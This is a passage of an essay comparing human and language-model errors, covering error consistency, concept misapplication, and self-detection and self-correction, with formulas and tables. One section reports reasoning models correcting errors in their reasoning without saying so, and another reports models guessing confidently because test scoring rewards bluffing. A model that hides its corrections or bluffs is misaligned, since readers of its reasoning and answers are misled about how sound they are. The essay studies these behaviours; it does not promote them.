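Reasoning made little difference to the main results. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made slightly fewer classification errors than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length (23.5% against 28.5%), but more editing errors (52% against 36%). Reasoning models were more consistent. When models judged in a separate conversation whether their own examples fitted the concept, GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. Consistent errors, such as the 5-8-5 error, are easy to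 predict once someone has found them.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the result as showing that models fail to apply concepts "in ways that no human who can give the definition would".

A related test of newer models has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions of technical terms that every model accepted. One original definition describes a system in which "the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog", and its replacement just leaves out "between the user and the system". Many software engineers would probably accept the falsified version too.

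### Counting shared mistakes

Research on vision has much better data on people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in a laboratory and 52 neural networks on the same 17 sets of altered pictures, which included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added visual noise. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. They made 85,120 judgments in total.

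The researchers compared errors picture by picture, using a measure known as error consistency. Two solvers who are usually right will agree on most pictures even if their errors have nothing in common, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that. Suppose one solver gets a proportion p of the pictures right and the other gets q right. If their errors are unrelated, the proportion on which both are right or both are wrong should be

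e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the actual proportion is a, their error consistency is

κ = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Identical errors give a κ of 1 and unrelated errors give 0.

Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. Then e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Errors in common | Actual agreement (a) | Error consistency (κ) |
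|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets of pictures. But people shared substantially more errors with one another than with the networks, while networks of very different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. Training on more pictures often made a network's errors more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025) found that κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 on a later set of distorted pictures.

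However, a machine can have a low κ just because it makes fewer mistakes than people, even if its errors aren't strange. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the highest possible κ depends on how closely the two accuracies match. If a machine gets 95 of the 100 pictures right and a person gets 80, κ can't exceed about 0.35, even if the person also misses all five pictures that the machine misses.

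Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring the pictures before giving them to a network raised its κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37, halving the gap between that agreement and the agreement among people. Blurring removes fine detail that people can hardly take in during a brief flash. About half of the gap therefore seems to have come from a difference in the visual detail available to people and the network, much as with the doctored photographs that Elsayed's team passed through a model of the retina.

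On one task, a few recent models now make errors similar to people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people at recognising 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared people's errors about as much as people shared one another's. The other 30 shared them less, at a median of 78% of that level. Their higher accuracy may explain part of the difference, but several were only as accurate as the leading four.

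The gap is still wide on questions about images. In *HumanVQA*, the best models agreed with the participants' consensus at a κ of about 0.4. When participants could take their time, each typically agreed with the others at a κ of 0.51 or 0.63, depending on the condition.

### Objects in unusual poses

How long people can look at a picture also affects the comparison. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people on computer-generated pictures of objects such as lawn mowers and folding chairs. Some objects were upright and others at odd angles. People chose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

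| Solver | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds did about as badly on unusual poses as the five networks. With no time limit, people took two seconds on average and hardly ever failed. The networks use a fixed amount of computation for each picture, so they couldn't have used more time. A critic with only the unlimited-time scores would conclude that people are robust to rotation and networks are not, rather than that both are equally brittle, as the 40-millisecond scores alone would suggest.

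The hurried people and the networks failed on different pictures, though. Details seem to have misled the networks. All five chose "matchstick" for a stretcher, perhaps because of its thin legs. People relied more on overall shape, and most chose "lampshade" for a jellyfish that every network recognised.

The choice of pictures probably makes the networks look more alike than they are. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 of the pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and they offered its wrong answer as the second label. The five networks got 54.2% of those pictures right, but 80.0% of the unusual poses that EfficientNet had recognised. Even 80% is far below people's accuracy with unlimited time.

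People's errors were also more varied than the networks' errors, which seems to conflict with the claim that human misunderstandings are few and predictable. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found something similar when people and language models had to give grammatical forms of invented words. The models mostly made the same kinds of error as people, but people also made odd ones, such as changing "fomputer" to "computer". These are probably slips rather than misunderstandings, so they don't refute the claim, but an examiner can't always tell the two apart from one wrong answer.

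### What is unfamiliar to a person?

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) object to critics' common claim that people can handle distribution shift and machines can't. They argue that "out of distribution", the usual term for cases unlike those a system learned from, has no clear meaning for people. Researchers can in principle list every picture a network learned from, but nobody has recorded the lifetime of experience a person learns from. A blurred photograph may be new to a network trained on sharp ones, but anyone who has looked through a misted window has seen something like it.

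Xu and colleagues therefore measure how difficult pictures are for people instead of how unfamiliar they are. For each distortion, they calculate

Δ = (average score on distorted pictures − average score on clear pictures) ÷ standard deviation of scores on clear pictures

The scores are people's accuracies, transformed to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. This puts blur, noise and other distortions on one scale. At the far end of the scale, people do no better than chance and no longer make the same errors, so there is no shared human error pattern for a machine to match.

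On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks, an older design, made errors more like people's than vision transformers did, but on very difficult pictures the transformers' errors were closer. Models trained on both pictures and text matched people's errors well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, but Xu and colleagues tested older models than the four that did so well on silhouettes.

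This scale makes comparisons fairer, but it can't settle whether people generalise further than machines, because a picture's difficulty isn't a reliable guide to how new it is. Testing this requires material that people have certainly never seen, such as the shuffled alphabets Lewis and Mitchell created.

### Similar mistakes on different problems

Two solvers can make the same kind of mistake on different problems, and error consistency doesn't detect this. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for such similarities in wrong answers to ARC's grid puzzles. They took a program that solves a puzzle correctly, had a language model suggest small changes to it, and kept only the versions that produced exactly the same wrong grid as a person or a reasoning model. They found a matching program for about half of the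 wrong answers.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Like people, models often used rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples or depended on the wrong feature. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell people's errors from those of the most accurate models, using the programs that matched the errors. The classifiers did not reliably beat guessing.

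Yet people and models had trouble with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The between-model figures exaggerate how alike models are in general, because three of the four "models" were the same one with different amounts of reasoning. The correlation between two separate groups of people would be a better baseline.

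Studies of language also give mixed results. *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch puzzles in which solvers look for one word that fits several clues. It found that wrong answers from two GPT-5.6 models and from the best human solver usually still fitted one or two of the clues. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of understanding dialogue, found that models' errors came from taking remarks too literally more often than people's did, as if "It's cold in here" could only be a comment on the temperature.

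Even when people and models show the same effect, its size can differ greatly. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of psychological tests, including the Stroop task, in which the solver names a colour and ignores a word that may name a different one. A conflicting word lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' average from 92.6% to 55.5%. But among nine of the largest models, the loss was only about 4 percentage points greater than people's. People did not take the text versions, so the format may account for some of the difference.

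### What unfamiliar errors show

Unfamiliar errors are a problem for anyone who relies on tests designed for people. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner can recognise a pedestrian in a chicken costume, because nearly everyone who can drive through a town could. A self-driving car might pass the same test and then fail to recognise that pedestrian. Its makers would have to test it on costumes, along with many other things that examiners have never needed to check.

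The experiment on definitions supports a similar conclusion. A person's correct definition of a concept is fairly good evidence that they can use it. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, including ones they often misapplied, so their definitions were much weaker evidence. This removes a reason to think the models understood the concepts, but it isn't a reason to think they didn't. Their errors in using the concepts might be such a reason, but to know how much those errors count, we would again need to know how often people who understand the concepts make the same errors.

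Even if people who understand something would never make a certain mistake, a machine that makes it might still understand. Concluding that it doesn't requires assuming that everything that understands must fail as people do. That assumption is doubtful even among people. Because Russian has no articles, a Russian engineer may write "I read book yesterday", a mistake that hardly any adult native speaker of English would make, and still follow difficult English texts perfectly well. Treating a machine's unfamiliar errors as proof that it lacks understanding comes close to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

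A critic can avoid that charge by arguing from what an error shows about the machine. The machine that accepts any poem with seven syllables in the middle line has the wrong rule for haiku, whether or not any person has ever had the same one. But one wrong answer doesn't establish this, since the machine might have miscounted. The critic would have to show that it accepts other such poems and rejects those whose middle line has a different number of syllables. Human-like errors don't prove understanding either, since they can have different causes in machines than in people, as may have happened with Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about everyday cause and effect.

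Different errors can be useful. If two people each get 80 of 100 pictures right and have a κ of 0.5, they miss the same 12 pictures. A person and a machine with the same accuracy but a κ of 0 have only 4 misses in common, so the machine is the better second opinion. Two machines that share most of their errors are a much poorer check on each other. But the person and the machine disagree on 32 pictures, twice as many as the two people, and someone has to work out which of them is right each time.

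## Detecting and correcting one's own errors

Defenders of the argument from brittleness also reply to "humans fail too" by saying that people notice their errors and recover. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may add up the prices and correct the answer. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi makes this argument in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He accepts that people are often wrong too, but writes that a language model "cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world".

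If this is right, a better first premise may be that anyone who understands a domain either copes with irrelevant changes or corrects the resulting errors when given a chance to check. Many of the human lapses that refuted the old premise don't refute this one, but it needs its own evidence.

### Four abilities

Recovering from an error depends on several abilities that can occur separately. A waiter adding up a bill may know that about one bill in twenty comes out wrong, and so can judge how likely the total is to be right. Noticing that this total looks too low for a table of six is error detection. Finding the right total without being told it is self-correction, and telling the customers about the mistake is reporting.

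People can detect an error and still be unable to correct it. In 1985 a traffic controller at a French station sent a train onto a single track while a late train was coming the other way. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes how the controller realised the mistake almost at once but had no way to contact the driver, and thirty-five people died. People can also correct an error without reporting it, as when a clerk quietly changes a figure.

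People can judge how likely they are to be right well or badly in two respects. Calibration is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are right. Discrimination is being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

| Student | Stated confidence | Calibration | Chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one (ties count half) |
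|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 70% for every answer | Perfect | 50% |
| Emil | 100% for the right answers, 90% for the wrong ones | Poor (97% sure on average) | 100% |
| Farah | 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | Perfect | 79% |

Emil is badly overconfident, but he could find every mistake by rechecking the 30 answers he gave 90% confidence. Farah would find 24 of her 30 mistakes by rechecking the 40 answers she doubted. Dora knows exactly how many mistakes to expect but can't tell which answers are wrong. Finding errors therefore depends on discrimination, while calibration matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

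### Slips that people catch

The best evidence for human recovery from error comes from very simple tasks. In a typical experiment, people press a button as fast as they can, with the right thumb when a light is blue and the left thumb when it is yellow. In the 1960s Patrick Rabbitt found that people could correct most of their wrong presses without being told they had made one. In one later experiment that Vidal and colleagues review, the correction came 179 milliseconds after the wrong press on average, while an ordinary correct press came 382 milliseconds after the signal appeared. People could hardly have restarted the task that quickly, so something in the brain must already have registered the error.

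Electrodes on the scalp pick up a possible error-detection signal, a burst of activity called the error negativity. It begins before the wrong press is complete and peaks shortly afterwards. But Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, found that people could become aware of an error without this signal. Awareness went with a later signal. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* also found that this later signal was larger after errors people noticed than after errors they missed.

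In four experiments reported in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) found that people were less accurate after an error, even with ample time to prepare, and tended to repeat the same slip. People slow down after an error, which looks like taking more care, so the experiments fixed when people had to respond and varied how long they had to prepare. The effect was small. Where it was largest, the estimated chance of carrying out a prepared response correctly fell from 96% to 91%.

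People may slow down after an error partly because it surprises them. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* describes experiments so difficult that right answers were rare, and people slowed down after those rather than after errors. Vidal and colleagues think that surprise disrupts performance at first, and that people then become more careful if the next task doesn't come too soon. That would explain why some studies find better accuracy after an error and others find worse, though Adkins and colleagues still found some impairment after a two-second gap.

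In all these experiments, people know which button is right, so they can detect a slip by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. Someone who answers "10 cents" has done what they meant to do, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

In Carl Martin Allwood's 1984 study, students thought aloud as they solved statistics problems and noticed about two thirds of their errors without help. They caught slips in carrying out a calculation much more often than errors in choosing a method. The reply that people recover from their errors is therefore well supported for slips, but most of the human failures on trick questions and altered puzzles are not slips of this sort.

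People may partly notice some of those failures. In 2013 Wim De Neys and colleagues compared the bat-and-ball problem with an easy version, in which the answer that comes to mind is correct. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version. De Neys takes this as a sign that they sensed something was wrong, though the lower confidence might also just reflect the original's harder wording. Either way, their confidence partly distinguished the wrong answer from the right one but didn't lead them to correct it.

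### Errors that people defend

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People detected at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. People usually failed to notice that the record of their decision had changed, even though they had made no mistake about which face they liked.

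Hall, Johansson, Emmanuel Trouche and Hugo Mercier used a similar trick on reasoning in 2016. People solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. They then judged answers and reasons attributed to other participants, but one answer and its reasons were their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong. The people who rejected their own wrong answers detected the error only when they thought someone else had made it.

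Most people also believe they are less biased than the average person, which Emily Pronin and colleagues named the bias blind spot in 2002. People who overrate how well they understand zips and helicopters, or who repeat an error on retest, have little reason to look for a mistake.

A more famous claim is that the weakest performers are the most overconfident. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people in the bottom quarter on tests of skills such as logic and grammar scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it.

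Critics replied that this pattern can arise even if weak performers have no less insight than others. Suppose that everyone, having no insight at all, guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, at about the 12th, overrates itself by 48 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, underrates itself by 28. Random error in the test scores exaggerates the pattern. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths fitted competing statistical models to large samples and found that weak performers were also worse at telling whether their answers were right. Kruger and Dunning's explanation may therefore be partly correct, though their original graph exaggerates the difference in insight.

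### Early models that made their answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again. In a separate condition, they used the answer key so that the models revised only wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Revising wrong answers only |
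|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Unaided review made every score worse. Rewording the request for review didn't help much. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on the arithmetic problems before review and 88% to 91% after it, across three different wordings.

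The last column seems to show that the models could correct errors once someone else had detected them, but the common-sense test had five options per question. A model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the rest, up to twice, would fix half its errors. Guessing alone would then have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of its rise to 89.7%. The improvement in arithmetic is better evidence, since those problems had no options to guess from.

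Students do better when they review exams. In 2005 Kruger and two colleagues examined the eraser marks on 1,561 exam papers and found that about half of the changes were from wrong to right and a quarter were from right to wrong. But the students chose which answers to reconsider, while Huang and colleagues made the models review every answer. Asking a model to look for problems also implies that there are some.

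*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was detecting the errors. Self-correction did work where answers were easy to check, as when a model lists politicians born in New York and can then check each name separately.

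Kamoi and colleagues also found that several positive results depended on a poor first attempt. One study gave the model incorrect examples before its first answer and good instructions before its revision. Any solver would seem to correct itself under those conditions.

### Fixing other people's errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated lack of knowledge from failure to use it by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The error might be as simple as saying that 1 + 1 is 3. The self-correction blind spot is

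1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28.4% of the time after its own (1 − 0.284 ÷ 0.80 = 0.645).

The models often lacked a prompt to look again, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In several standard collections, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

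This resembles what Trouche and colleagues found in people, who rejected their own bad arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's. The causes may well differ, since Tsui attributes the models' failure to training data, while people may have motives for defending what they have said. But failing to correct one's own errors while correcting other people's can't be what separates machines from beings that understand. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction did not explain why producing an error should make a model worse at detecting it.

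### Models that backtrack

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and they are much better at finding errors in worked solutions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that GPT-4 identified the first wrong step 44% of the time in multistep arithmetic, compared with 91% for o3. On a bracket-matching task, the figures were 17% and 89%.

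Von Recum and colleagues then tampered with the reasoning of nine open models. They took problems that every model had solved, stopped each solution partway, altered it and let the model continue. Most of the models nearly always recovered, even from false steps and invented mathematical facts. In the median model, recovering from a false fact made the reasoning about 20% longer, and recovering from an irrelevant Wikipedia passage made it about 158% longer.

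Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its meaning did more harm than adding false steps. The share of sentences in a model's reasoning that expressed doubt, such as "let me check", fell from about 15% to about 8% after the rewording. The models had apparently picked up a more assertive style and checked less. So the habit that protects these models from errors is brittle, since a change of style alone weakens it.

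Models can also backtrack when they reason through internal activity instead of written steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied one such model, which settled on one answer and then switched to another on 32% of questions. It ended on the right answer in 52% of these switches. In 72% of them, the abandoned answer was the wrong option whose wording was most like the question's, so the model gave up a right answer in at most 28%. The model was also more accurate on the questions where it switched, but that alone doesn't prove that switching helped, because those questions may have differed in other ways.

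Model size still matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly worked solutions to 100 arithmetic problems, with and without a wrong sum.

| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The small models mostly carried the wrong sum through to the end. They may have been following instructions, since they were asked to continue the solution, and a person who trusted the source might do the same. The test also involved correcting someone else's work rather than their own.

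### Inserted errors and natural ones

Researchers insert errors so that they know where the error is, but an inserted error may be unusually easy to catch. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On school arithmetic, three of the models ended their reasoning with a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so much more often.

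Silent recovery continued on newly written problems, whose answers the models were unlikely to have remembered. It also continued when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, which made it harder to solve the problem again. The models could therefore correct errors without reporting them, which would mislead anyone who reads a model's reasoning to judge whether its answer is sound.

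The models rarely recovered from their own errors. Without any tampering, they reasoned to a wrong conclusion on about 4% to 18% of school arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and corrected only about 5% to 11% of those conclusions in their final answers. Tsui likewise found that when errors the models had left uncorrected appeared to come from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

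These figures are low partly because of selection. They leave out errors that a reasoning model catches while it is still working, so they cover only the errors its checks have already missed. People would also find few of the mistakes left in an exam paper they had already checked twice. Leftover errors therefore make recovery look too hard, while inserted errors make it look too easy. A fair measure would count every error from the moment a solver makes it, as Allwood did with the students.

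### Confidence and the reward for guessing

Models can have good information about their own accuracy. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated before its final stage of training and noticeably less so afterwards. Quattrociocchi's claim that a model cannot know when it is wrong is therefore too strong if "know" means having a usable signal. If it means having beliefs about the world, neither these results nor any test of recovery would settle the matter.

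People still seem to have been better than chatbots at learning from how a task went. In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as trivia quizzes. The two groups' confidence was about equally accurate overall, but people were better at adjusting theirs after a task. In a game of identifying sketches, Google's Gemini got fewer than one of 20 right on average, then estimated that it had got about 14. Those chatbots are now several generations old and were particularly weak at vision.

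In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of models' overconfidence to how developers score them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only if the chance p of being right were above 75%, since only then is p − 3(1 − p) positive.

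Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Outside exams, students learn when to express doubt because a confident mistake can have serious consequences. On this account, a model's failure to report uncertainty may be a trained habit rather than a sign that it lacks the relevant information.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models on arithmetic questions that had no answer. The models reliably objected when a question left out essential information or cited made-up evidence, but they tended to calculate an answer when it rested on an impossible premise. The French schoolchildren who worked out the captain's age did much the same. None of the four models is among the strongest now, and Golsefid's comparison doesn't include people.

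### A fair test of recovery

To compare how well people and models recover from errors, a study should first have both answer the same problems, including altered ones, under good conditions. They would state their confidence in each answer, then review their work after being told only that it may or may not contain errors. Nobody would use the answer key to keep correct answers from being changed.

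People and models need the same number of chances to revise and comparable tools, so that a model that can run code is compared with people who have a calculator or spreadsheet. Because models write so much faster, each side should get enough time that more would hardly improve its scores, rather than the same number of minutes. Some solvers would get no feedback, some would be told that at least one answer was wrong, and some would see their own work presented as someone else's. At the end, all of them would report what they had changed and why.

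A control group should spend the same effort solving the problems again from scratch. Otherwise, improvement from a second attempt could be mistaken for error detection. Huang and colleagues found that copies of a model debating one another scored 83.0% on arithmetic after producing nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

The results should count damage as well as repairs. If a solver gets a proportion p right at first, then spoils a proportion d of the right answers and fixes a proportion r of the wrong ones, accuracy after review is

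p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Review improves the score only if r, the share of wrong answers fixed, is greater than d × p ÷ (1 − p), where d is the share of right answers spoiled and p is the initial accuracy. GPT-4 began at 95.5% on school arithmetic, so if it spoiled 2% of its right answers, it would have had to fix more than 42% of its wrong ones to improve its score. A student who began at 70% and spoiled 2% would have to fix only about 5%. Judging self-correction by the change in overall score therefore makes strong solvers look worse at it than weak ones.

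Nobody seems to have run this whole test. Zhao and colleagues' study of trap questions comes closest. It warned both students and models, but only the students got a second try prompted by their own mistake. Repeating the study with a current reasoning model and the same feedback for both groups would be an easy way to begin.

### Part of understanding, a sign of it, or a separate skill

It seems too strict to say that people understand something only if they can correct their own errors about it. Trouche and colleagues' participants understood enough logic to reject a bad argument, though they hadn't rejected it when they made it themselves. Detecting errors doesn't require understanding either. A simple program can use the last digit of a payment card number to detect any single mistyped digit without understanding anything about payments.

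There is better evidence that self-correction is partly a separate skill. Tsui's 5,306 training examples made the model better at correcting mathematical errors, even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The model probably learned to check its work and learned little mathematics. So two solvers with the same grasp of a subject may differ in robustness because only one checks its work.

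But checking also requires something to check against. Von Recum and colleagues found that a strong model recovered on 97% of problems when it continued a weak model's altered reasoning, while the weak model recovered on only 67% when it continued the strong model's reasoning. Someone who doesn't know roughly what a bill for six people should come to won't notice that the total is too low, however long they look at it.

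Self-correction can therefore be a sign of understanding without being part of it. The invented solvers from earlier fail a test 30% of the time if they understand and 90% of the time if they don't, so one failure has a weight of 3. Suppose that, given a chance to review, those who understand fix 70% of their failures and those who don't understand fix 10%.

| Result | With understanding | Without understanding | Weight |
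|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that remains after review | 9% | 81% | 9 in favour of no understanding |
| Failure that the solver fixes | 21% | 9% | 2.3 in favour of understanding |

With these rates, a failure that survives review is three times as strong a sign of no understanding as a failure without review, and a failure that the solver fixes is evidence of understanding. The defenders are right that recovery matters, but the same calculation applies to a reasoning model that writes a wrong answer, rechecks it and replaces it with the right one. The weights also depend on how often people who understand a problem fix their errors on it. If they fixed only 10%, as may happen with a question as misleading as the one about the stew, the chance to review would add nothing to the original weight of 3.
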